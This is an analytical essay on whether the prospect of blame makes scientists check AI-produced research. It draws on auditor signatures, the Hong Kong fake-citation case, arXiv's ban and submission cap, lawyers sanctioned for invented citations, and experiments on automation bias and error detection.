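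The Many Co-Authors Project was mainly a survey of who had held the data, and the organizers published the answers without vetting them. Some coauthors went further on their own. Juliana Schroeder, one of the six organizers, looked for the raw data from every experiment in her papers with Gino and tried to rerun the analyses, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Seadle's *The Many Co-Authors Project*.

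What Gino's coauthors could have seen before publication varied from study to study, and the organizers evidently couldn't tell from the papers. But Schroeder's audit shows that at least some checking was possible once somebody decided to do it.

The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Business School Professor Francesca Gino’s Research Collaborators Launch ‘Many Co-Authors Project’* (2023) reports that the project's organizers hoped to correct the scientific record and to protect Gino's coauthors, including themselves, from allegations.

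That fits the earlier calculation, in which a 20-hour check saved only 1.2 hours because just 2% of flaws became public. If a scandal draws enough critical readers to a scientist's papers that half of the flaws will become public, the same check saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 500, or 30 hours, as long as coauthors who report a flaw themselves avoid the penalty. Coauthors who ignored the data for years and then audited everything may have been responding to incentives all along. If so, the penalty motivates checking, but mostly after the flawed papers are published.

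### Auditors who sign their names

Accounting offers a cleaner test, because regulators made one responsible person more visible while the work stayed much the same. The engagement partner who leads an audit of a company's accounts takes responsibility for work that junior staff have largely done. Their position is fairly close to that of a scientist who approves an agent's paper. For a long time the public saw only the audit firm's name on the report. Britain then required the partner to sign it personally.

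Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature became mandatory. In the first year, companies reported fewer abnormal accruals, which are unusual accounting entries with no matching movement of cash and can be a sign of manipulation. Companies also became less likely to reach an earnings threshold, as we would expect if auditors were allowing less manipulation. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express reservations about the accounts. Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries, and the results generally supported the view that the signature had improved audits.

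Qualified reports are the most relevant measure because an auditor who issues one is refusing to give full approval. The other measures describe the companies' accounts and are only indirect evidence of what the auditor did. More qualified reports suggest that partners rubber-stamped less, though a nervous partner might also add reservations without having checked more.

Fees also rose. Partners may have charged for extra work or only for the extra risk of having their names on the report. The client paid in either case, but nobody pays a scientist more for spending another 20 hours checking a coauthor's data.

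The American rule, which took effect in 2017, required audit firms to name the engagement partner in a public filing with their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found little effect. Audit quality improved around that time, but using a difference-in-differences comparison, they could not convincingly attribute the improvement to the rule on eight of nine measures, as CPA Practice Advisor (2019) reports. Chan Li worked on both the British and the American studies, so the difference in findings isn't simply a disagreement between rival research groups.

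Some of the difference may come from what the two rules required. A signature is a deliberate act at the moment of approval, and it appears on the audit report itself. In the United States, the partner's name goes on a separate document called Form AP, and naming the partner in the audit report is voluntary, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Weaver's *Will Naming the Lead Auditor Improve your Audit Quality?* quotes Cunningham and colleagues suggesting that a name on a form may do little to make partners feel accountable.

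Naming American audit partners may also have given them little more to fear than before. Accounting firms argued that internal quality controls and outside oversight already held partners to account. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant reaction in share prices when the forms naming partners appeared. If investors ignore the name, publishing it does not increase the partner's exposure.

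However, not all the American evidence is negative. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found significantly better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of the same rule. Audit quality was rising anyway, so the estimated effect depends heavily on how a study estimates what would have happened without the rule. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* reports that findings from other countries are also mixed.

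A reasonable reading is that naming a person can improve checking if it changes what that person has to lose. This modestly supports the argument from blame, but it doesn't carry over easily to science, because checking is an auditor's whole job and regulators inspect how well auditors do it. Scientists already put their names on their papers, so they have had the equivalent of the American rule for centuries. The British result would be more relevant to a scientist who had to sign for a particular check.

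### Checks that leave no trace

Defenders of shared blame can reply that the scandals are a misleading sample. When a coauthor's check works, the flawed paper never appears and nobody outside the team hears about the error. Guidance from the University of Amsterdam describes a researcher whose coauthor found a mistake in the statistical analysis before submission, so there was no retraction or correction to count.

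The reply is right about the scandals. Cases like Darsee's and Schön's can show how checking fails but not how often, because the flaws that coauthors catch before publication usually stay private. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 draft papers have a serious flaw, that coauthors check a random half of the drafts, and that a check finds 60% of the flaws. Coauthors then fix 60 papers, and 140 flawed ones are published. If 2% of the remaining flaws become public, people hear about roughly three failures and none of the 60 successes.

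Successful checks should still show up in a comparison of published papers. In the example, 20% of the unchecked papers are flawed when published, compared with 8% of the checked ones. A researcher could find that gap without knowing about the 60 repairs. Veldkamp and colleagues looked for such a gap in p-values and didn't find one. Walsh and colleagues found one in retractions, though fraud may explain part of it. So the argument about unseen successes allows for some optimism, but it isn't a substitute for evidence.

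Some checks made after publication are visible in self-reported retractions. The person who checked may have been an innocent coauthor or the one who made the mistake, and their reasons for checking are unknown.

Better records would help. In *Co-pilot 2.0*, Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues set out to repeat the psychology study using the contribution statements that PLOS journals publish by default, so they wouldn't have to rely on authors answering a survey. But a statement that two people analysed the data doesn't show whether one of them repeated the other's work.

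Drafts and old versions of analysis code would reveal more. The Schön investigators learned a great deal from electronic drafts that still contained the plotting data. If ordinary teams shared such files, researchers could count the errors removed between the first draft and submission and see who removed them. The files would have to include abandoned projects, because the most successful checks are those that lead a team to drop a paper, and these are the hardest to find.

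Even a complete record of checking wouldn't show that blame caused it, because people also check to make sure they're right. To separate the two motives, researchers need to compare people whose exposure to blame changed with similar people whose exposure didn't. Mongeon and Larivière made such a comparison for innocent coauthors, but they didn't measure accuracy. Researchers could run statcheck on psychology papers by such coauthors and see whether their error rate fell relative to that of controls. A fall would suggest that people who had once shared the blame became more careful, although the comparison would leave out those who had stopped publishing.

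An experiment could test whether the prospect of blame is enough to make coauthors check each other's work. Before submission, researchers could tell a random half of coauthors that the published paper would name them as the person who verified the results, and then count the corrections each group made.

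## Who signs AI-produced papers and what penalties they face

The prospect of blame can make a scientist check an agent's work only if the blame would fall on that scientist, as it usually would when humans sign the paper. In 2025 a professor in Hong Kong gave up an associate deanship because a student's AI tool had invented references in a paper the two published together. But the clearest penalties are for visible carelessness, such as citing a paper that doesn't exist, and have little to do with whether the findings are right. A supervisor can avoid them by correcting the text without checking the findings. When a company or an AI model signs the paper, readers may have no individual scientist to blame.

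### Human authors for a model's ideas

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The three, who are the only authors named on the paper, verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

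If the proof failed, these three would take the blame and could hardly shift it to the model. Verification is one of the few things they say they contributed, so readers would fault them for missing the error. Being open about how little they contributed also means they get less credit if the proof is right. They take the usual risk for a smaller reward, which is a good reason to check carefully but also a reason for less scrupulous authors to disclose less.

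*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites their paper, has a vaguer acknowledgement, crediting two versions of Astra with helping to develop "some proofs" and with drafting and exposition. Readers can't tell which proofs Astra helped with, so they would probably blame the authors for an error in any proof. The authors have protected themselves in another way, by releasing files for their shortest-path results in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

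Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI.

In February 2026, four theoretical physicists posted a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil, who works for OpenAI. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett explain in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that Weil signed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. This gives the model some visible credit while keeping every listed author a person. If the paper turned out to be flawed, the physicists would risk much the same penalties as they would with any human coauthor. Weil would risk them too, but a technology executive's career probably depends less on physicists' trust.

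### Companies and models as authors

OpenAI signs mathematics papers as a company, while its competitor Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to the same Quanta article.

A dispute in August 2026 gives some idea of what a company can lose. In a paper of nearly 250 pages, OpenAI had announced ten results from Astra, each solving or advancing a long-standing problem. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its central argument had first appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. Miller called the omissions systematic and said they pointed to research misconduct. The other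 result, in group theory, a branch of algebra, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said in its announcement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected it.

A university could investigate a professor accused of misconduct, and colleagues could stop citing the professor's earlier work. OpenAI doesn't answer to a university or depend on citations. It may have lost goodwill among mathematicians, but the dispute did not stop it from publishing. By October it had released hundreds more papers, and the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin was warning that such releases could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). One more failure among 700 papers would hardly change the company's overall record.

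A company's signature also makes it hard to see who at the company was careless. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed the exaggeration on the company's publicity. Colleagues would need to know who the mathematicians and publicists were to reward the former or penalize the latter.

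When the author is Claude, even less of the loss falls on a person. Nobody can dismiss a model or refuse it promotion. Readers can stop trusting it, but the penalty would then spill over to every paper produced with the same version, including careful work by scientists who had nothing to do with the failure. This would give Anthropic a reason to improve the model and screen what it releases, but an employee deciding whether to read one more proof would bear only a tiny part of the penalty.

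When a company publishes its own paper, no journal editor can retract it, so the company would have to retract it itself. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to both papers on the companies' pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

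That hardly matters for these two proofs, because both passed Lean's check. Anyone can rely on the result whether or not a human at either company read every line, so the threat of blame is much less necessary in this part of mathematics. Laboratory biology and social science have no equivalent check. Software can confirm that an analysis runs and that its numbers match the text, but it can't confirm that the sample was the right one to study.

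### The case for human-only authorship

Resnik and colleagues argue that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. They also object to calling an agent a "scientist". They say the people who use agents are responsible for overseeing them carefully, disclosing accurately what the agents did, and answering questions and concerns about the work from other scientists and the public. Careful oversight would require some checking before publication, but how much is less clear, since Resnik and colleagues leave the related obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate agents to future research.

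Mathematicians have taken a similar position. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and thousands of people have signed, reserves credit for humans and holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness and accuracy of the citations. Part of the reasoning is that mathematics depends on authors who both take credit for a discovery and accept responsibility for its correctness. If a model took the credit, no one would be responsible. The declaration also warns that AI can obscure the human labour behind a result. Miller made much the same complaint two months later.

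A person can sign a paper without understanding it. If a model had all the ideas and nobody can follow the proof, readers who see a human name will wrongly assume that someone has vouched for it. Naming the model or the company is more honest in that case. This is probably the best argument for the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, although more accurate credit does not expose anyone to blame.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) makes separate recommendations for results that a mathematician fully understands and results that nobody understands. The recommendations draw on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians about a case in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the traditional way, with a preprint, peer review and talks to colleagues. If nobody understands it,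 the AI company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, have the proof formalized as far as possible, and publish the prompts, the name of the model and the estimated cost. The company should also report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, and pay for the work of understanding the results.

Having to give talks on a paper may give a scientist more reason to check it than signing it does. A scientist who approved a paper without reading it can go undetected for years, but an hour of questions from specialists would soon reveal it, even if the paper happened to be right. This embarrassment is likely and would come sooner than a retraction, which is unlikely anyway. However, a scientist who publishes a paper a week can't give a seminar on each one, and most papers are never presented at a seminar.

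The recommendations ask companies to take particular steps before or at release, rather than relying on anyone losing standing afterwards. A company that ignored these duties would face criticism but no formal sanction. The recommendations' authors would in any case prefer that companies stopped testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use.

### The University of Hong Kong case

The best-documented penalty for a senior scientist involves AI-assisted work rather than work by an AI agent. In October 2025, *China Population and Development Studies* published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong". The lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author, who was responsible for oversight, was Paul Yip, a chair professor and associate dean there. According to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong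 university probe*, at least 20 of the 61 references appeared not to exist. Some had identifiers or links that led nowhere.

The problem became public on social media. Yip said the student had used AI to help with the references and hadn't verified them, and that he himself learned of this only after seeing the allegations online. He apologized for himself and the student but denied any breach of academic integrity, saying the paper's content was not fabricated. The journal, on whose editorial board Yip sat, said the data and the main conclusion were sound and promised a correction.

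The university was stricter. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that by 17 December the university's investigation had confirmed that AI had invented some of the citations and that the student had not disclosed this. Yip had stepped down as associate dean and left the faculty and university research committees. He had also asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did two days before the announcement. The student faced the university's disciplinary procedures.

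So it was no defence that a subordinate had made the mistake or that the senior author hadn't known. The university treated Yip as someone who should have checked, even though it was clear who had used the AI. This gives some support to the argument from blame, whereas Jin and colleagues found that eminent coauthors lose little. Both may be right, because an employer can take away an administrative post, while Jin and colleagues measured whether strangers kept citing old papers. Nobody can yet say whether Yip's earlier work will lose citations, and the measures RTHK lists don't include the loss of his professorship.

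At least four other people signed the paper, including a government statistician and academics at other universities. Yip said they had given advice and helped with the data analysis. RTHK mentions no action against any of them, and the university had no authority over those it didn't employ. Such coauthors could reasonably conclude that only the lead and corresponding authors need to worry about references.

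Any of the coauthors could have found the invented references with only the manuscript and a search engine. One reference listed Yip himself as an author of a paper he had never written, which he could have noticed just by reading the list. Two rounds of peer review also missed the invented references. Robert Davison, who edits another journal, told The Star that he can quickly spot fake citations because he knows many authors in his field, and that some fakes have been attributed to him.

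The case shows what a university did once the story was public, but it provides little evidence of how likely such a story is to become public. A journal article with 20 missing sources and a well-known professor as an author is an attractive target for critics. A less prominent author might have faced only the correction that the journal first proposed.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a penalty that doesn't depend on an employer. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained the rule in a post that FlowingData reproduces. Each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its content, however it was produced. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model generated, arXiv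 bans them for a year. After that, they can post a paper only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. Dietterich's examples of such evidence were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers from the experiments.

The rule applies to coauthors as well as the person who used the AI. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv typically holds all authors jointly responsible if they all agreed to be on the paper. This condition protects people who were listed without being asked. arXiv treats listing someone without consent as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions involved. arXiv also makes an exception for very large teams. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the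 main punishment to the collaboration, though it may also suspend that member.

For a small team, this is a better design for joint liability than retraction. Stiglitz's village borrowers monitored each other because they could easily see what their neighbours were doing, and coauthors can look up references just as easily, without the raw data, specialist knowledge or a difficult conversation with a professor. Excluding teams of thousands also makes sense, since each member would leave the checking to somebody else.

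The severity of the penalty depends on what happens after the year ends. A writer at Economist Writing Every Day pointed out that a permanent requirement for prior peer review amounts to a lifetime ban from using arXiv as a preprint server, and said that some researchers who had welcomed the rule then became nervous. Sigurðsson later described a milder policy to CERN Courier, in which a suspended author can ask for reinstatement and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. After three such papers, he said, there is typically no further restriction.

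Authors can also appeal against the ban itself, according to Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). It is less clear who decides an appeal or what would persuade them.

The number of bans is also unclear. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet retelling a report from *Nature*, says in May arXiv banned a group of authors over invented references. It gives no figure and may only be loosely describing the new rule.

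### Whether the ban can deter anyone

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. He told Times Higher Education that, by one estimate, authors will post thousands of arXiv manuscripts with invented references every year. The same research found nearly 150,000 such references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. ArXiv staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If they pursued only a few, the risk might be too small to change anybody's behaviour.

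Richardson is right that the chance of a ban matters, but it may not have to be very high. Suppose, to invent a case, that a reference list compiled by AI has a 20% chance of containing a paper that doesn't exist. Looking up every entry takes two hours and catches any inventions, and a ban would cost the author the equivalent of 500 hours. If $r$ is the chance that an invented reference leads to a ban, looking up the list saves

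$$0.2 \times r \times 500 = 100r \text{ hours}$$

so it is worth two hours of an author's time whenever $r$ is above 2%. If 5,000 offending papers appeared in a year, arXiv would have to ban the authors of about 100. That is a lot of work for a small staff but doesn't seem impossible. Authors would also have to believe the risk was that high, and arXiv could help by publishing the number of bans.

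According to CERN Courier, arXiv uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers, and readers can report the ones it misses. Sigurðsson said that testing and deploying such tools is a bigger problem than building them, because they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

A ban also works only if the author can't return under another name. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to have an institutional email address and either previous publications or an established user's endorsement, according to 澎湃新闻. That should make bans harder to evade, though it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

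Informal disapproval may add to the penalty. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* reports that Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, argued on social media that the ban was too harsh. He compared the offence to one that deserves a speeding ticket, but agreed that people should think less of authors who include AI-generated references. Other users called him dishonest and a fraud. People who react this strongly to someone just for defending leniency would presumably think badly of a colleague caught with invented references, but angry posts are poor evidence of what a hiring committee would do.

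### The cap on submissions

In October 2026 arXiv began limiting how many papers each person can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. Submissions reached 40,363 in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its tools.

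Each submitter can now send in up to two papers per calendar month, including any that are rejected, and have up to three under consideration at once (Avasthi, 2026). The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who signs it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. Total submissions kept rising at first. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September.

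The cap can encourage checking in a way a ban can't, because it reduces the number of papers a scientist gives up by spending time on a check. In the earlier example, a supervisor who spent ten hours on each agent-produced paper gave up two papers by spending 20 hours on a check. Under the cap, a supervisor who submits alone can post at most 24 papers a year on arXiv, which take only 240 hours at ten hours each. More time can't produce more arXiv papers, so the supervisor might as well spend it improving those 24. A rejected paper also uses up one of the month's two submissions, which is a small but fairly certain penalty for sending in careless work.

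The supervisor may not spend the extra time checking. They could have the agent write ten papers a month and submit the two most impressive, and a surprising result that is wrong often looks more impressive than a dull one that is right. They could also submit papers elsewhere. 澎湃新闻 quotes Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI peer review, as saying that papers arXiv rejects will become another platform's problem.

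Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Researchers whose agents run analyses overnight can now answer a question in days, and Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. That condition weakens the objection, because a moderator can't tell from a manuscript whether a person judged the results. But the cap holds back careful researchers as well as careless ones, and Sigurðsson has conceded that it delays many good papers.

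### Visible traces and wrong results

The University of Hong Kong and arXiv both reacted to signs that nobody had checked the text. Neither had to show that a finding was wrong. Different flaws in the same paper can therefore have very different consequences:

| Flaw | What an outsider needs to find it | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a paper that doesn't exist | A search engine | A ban from arXiv, and sometimes retraction |
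| A chatbot's remark left in the text | A quick read | A ban from arXiv |
| An earlier idea used without credit | Knowledge of the field | Criticism and a correction |
| A mistake in the analysis code | The code, the data and several days | Usually nothing, because few people look |

Dietterich has good reason to treat traces as serious. He wrote, in a post that FlowingData reproduces, that evidence that the authors didn't check the model's output "means we can’t trust anything in the paper". Someone who leaves a chatbot's request for real data in a paper probably hasn't tested the statistics either.

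But the absence of visible traces is much weaker evidence of care. Suppose that half of all AI-assisted papers were not properly checked, and that visible traces appear in 10% of the unchecked papers and 0.5% of the checked ones. A paper with a trace is then about 95% likely to be unchecked, while a paper without one is still 47% likely to be, barely below the initial 50%. A ban based on traces would rarely penalize a careful author, but it would miss nine out of ten unchecked papers.

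Basing the ban on wrong results instead would be hard. Careful scientists also publish mistakes, and if an honest error could get them banned for a year, they would have a strong reason to hide it. Errors are also seldom obvious enough for a moderator to confirm, and arXiv's volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 papers a day.

Authors can respond to a rule about traces by removing them. Looking up references is easy to automate, so a supervisor can have one program write a paper and another confirm that every source exists. The risk of a ban then falls almost to zero without anyone reading the paper. The 20-hour check of the findings is still worth only 1.2 hours, because an error in the code leaves nothing in the text for arXiv to find. FlowingData raises a related question about how the rule will hold up as AI mistakes become less obvious.

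Inaccurate citations were a common failure of Sakana AI's older system, while its newer one has an agent that compares each draft with the data. If such audits remove careless-looking mistakes first, scientists who supervise agents will face less risk of penalties under the current rules, even if the share of wrong findings stays the same.

Expert readers can find less obvious faults, as OpenAI learned in August. Fournier-Facio told Howlett that he had read the group theory result as he would a human's work, and he and his colleagues soon found it less original than it had seemed. But the ten results addressed famous problems, and specialists rushed to read them. An ordinary agent-produced paper, one of 42,000 submissions in a month, is unlikely to get that kind of attention from experts.

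## Whether supervisors check AI output and catch its errors

A supervisor who would take the blame for a wrong paper can still fail to check the agent's work, or check it and miss the error. The evidence on whether accountable people check is mixed. In flight simulators, pilots who felt accountable double-checked automated systems more often, but attempts to make pilots accountable had no clear effect. American lawyers keep filing citations invented by AI even though judges fine them for it.

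The evidence on whether checking catches errors is more discouraging. Research teams given seven hours to check published studies missed most of the coding errors that others had already found. Access to the code and logs helps, and so does knowing the subject well enough to have done the work oneself. A physicist with both advantages still needed about a week to correct a paper that an AI model had drafted in three days.

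### Accountability and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice despite contrary evidence. A supervisor risks an omission error by assuming an analysis is sound because the agent's own audit found nothing wrong.

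Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid, and the rest used only the flight instruments. The students with the aid responded to important events far less often. So people with a mostly reliable assistant can be worse at noticing problems than people without one.

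In a further experiment, published in 2000, the same three researchers found that people they held accountable for accuracy made fewer automation errors. Wilkins cites this result in a thesis on accountability and automation, but adds that there is surprisingly little research on the subject because most accountability studies concern people dealing with other people.

The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier report from the same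 group, also describes its results in terms of people who saw themselves as accountable.

The difference between imposed and felt accountability matters for AI-generated research because a journal can impose accountability but can't make scientists feel it. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, the feeling doesn't cause the checking, and no rule could reproduce it. Professional pilots may also have already felt so accountable that the accountability imposed in the experiment added little. Either explanation could apply to scientists. Similarly, the studies of audit partners found clearer effects from a signature than from a name on a separate form.

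Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember cues that had never been there when they explained their decisions. A scientist could similarly misremember checking an agent's work, so people surveyed about how carefully they check AI output may overstate their care even when they answer honestly.

In the survey that Achim cites, 46% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If an agent reduced the work on a paper from 500 hours to 10, a quarter of the time saved would be more than 120 hours, and nobody who publishes a paper a week can spend that long on each one. The figure probably describes people using AI for smaller tasks, such as drafting a paragraph or a short program, and it doesn't measure how many errors they found.

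More recent work on language models suggests that making a check easier can help without any added threat. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model. The researchers prepared the model's answers in advance, so they controlled which were wrong and which came with sources or explanations. When an answer came with sources, people relied less on the model's wrong answers and more on its right ones. Explanations did more than sources to make people accept right answers, but they didn't offer the same protection against wrong ones. In the checking condition described earlier, sources reduce the effort of a check and leave the penalty unchanged. A supervisor who gets a fluent explanation from an agent may therefore be less well protected against its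 errors than one who gets a link to the data.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers offer a larger test outside the laboratory. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, yet since 2023 many filings have cited cases that a language model made up. Lawyers can easily check for this by looking up every case in a legal database. Mistakes are also much more likely to be exposed than in science, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for them. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes one case in which the defendants repeatedly pointed out the invented authorities and then sought sanctions over them.

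The penalties can be severe. In another case from the same account, an appeals court fined each attorney $15,000, ordered them to pay double costs and more than $30,000 of their opponents' legal fees, and referred them for possible discipline. If such accountability reliably made people check AI output, we would expect invented citations to be rare by now.

Supervisors have often failed to catch AI errors in court filings. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with invented AI content. It listed 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025, according to Willison (2025). heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that the total had passed 1,300 by April 2026, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 1,545 on 4 June. By 12 October the United States alone had 1,492 entries, according to the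 legal technology company Vaquill AI.

Many of these people were representing themselves, so they had no law licence or legal reputation to lose. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* reports that such people accounted for more than 60% of American cases. But the number of cases involving lawyers has grown too. In February 2026 a federal appeals court cited 239 cases of invented citations by American lawyers, and Vaquill AI counted 587 in October. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large increase.

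The number of cases can grow even if lawyers check as carefully as before. For example, if five times as many filings involve AI as a year ago, and courts are twice as likely to notice an invented citation, cases will rise tenfold. The Note gives 25 American cases for early 2025 and 249 for the last quarter of that year, about a tenfold rise. It reports nearly as many for the first quarter of 2026. If AI use was still growing, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have begun to fall, which would fit a deterrent effect.

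Later figures make that less likely. The American total was about 800 in April and 1,492 in October, an increase of roughly 350 a quarter. Some of these may be older cases that Charlotin had only just found. Charlotin also warns that the database doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so we can't use the figures to work out what proportion of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, or how many lawyers caught it in time. Most lawyers who use AI may well check its citations, but the figures do show that heavy fines and public embarrassment don't make all of them check.

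This is a problem for the argument from blame, because the sums favour checking here far more than they do in science. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of AI-drafted briefs contain a false citation, that the court or the other side catches half of them, and that getting caught costs a lawyer $10,000 in fines, fees and lost business. Looking up the citations then saves

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$500$$

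per brief, which is probably worth an hour of most lawyers' time. A lawyer who still doesn't look may have misjudged the odds, or may trust the software too much. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which even specialized legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering, gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. Someone who has paid for such a tool might reasonably, and wrongly, think it has already done the checking.

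Larger fines would help little if the problem is misplaced trust. They would also have little effect on a scientist who thinks an agent's built-in audit has made a second check unnecessary.

### How many errors a check finds

The best measure of what a diligent check can find is a randomized experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. In 2024 they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of about three. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few of the main results, look for coding errors, and propose two further tests of the findings.

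The researchers also randomly assigned each team to one of three ways of working. Some teams couldn't use AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the third group, ChatGPT led the work, and the humans weren't supposed to read the article or look at the data and code themselves.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
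| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

Major errors were those that could in theory affect a study's claims, such as a mistake in how the code defined one of the main variables. Across all three groups, the teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. The last row of the table is only a rough guide because it combines that average with the estimated differences between groups. Still, even the teams without AI seem to have found little more than a fifth of them.

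Earlier, a 20-hour check was assumed to find 60% of serious flaws. Three people working for seven hours make 21 hours, so this is a fairly close match, and 60% now looks generous. At 22%, the check saves its author

$$0.2 \times 0.22 \times 0.02 \times 500 = 0.44 \text{ hours}$$

or about 26 minutes, down from 1.2 hours. A supervisor who knows how little a check is likely to find has even less reason to make one.

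The comparison isn't exact, because the teams also spent time reproducing the results and designing new tests, and they were seeing the study for the first time. Someone who has supervised a project from the start should know where to look for errors. But a supervisor, unlike a stranger, has usually come to hope that the result is right.

Reproducing a result is also much easier than finding what is wrong with it. Before each event, the organizers had reproduced the selected results of every study, including those with known errors, after only minor adjustments such as changing file locations. An agent that audits a draft by comparing it with the data behind it could also pass such a study, because faulty code can still produce the reported numbers.

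A supervisor who uses one AI system to help check another most resembles the AI-assisted teams. Those teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, a statistically significant difference. But they didn't miss significantly more of the known errors, so it isn't certain that ChatGPT made them worse at checking in general. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants working with AI may have partly shifted responsibility to it.

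The participants had little reason to resist that temptation. They all became coauthors of the study whatever their results, and nobody paid them for finding errors. A supervisor whose career was at risk might check more carefully, so the experiment doesn't completely separate ability from effort. However, the participants were in a room full of colleagues and knew they were part of an experiment, which probably gave them a stronger incentive than most scientists have when they approve a manuscript alone.

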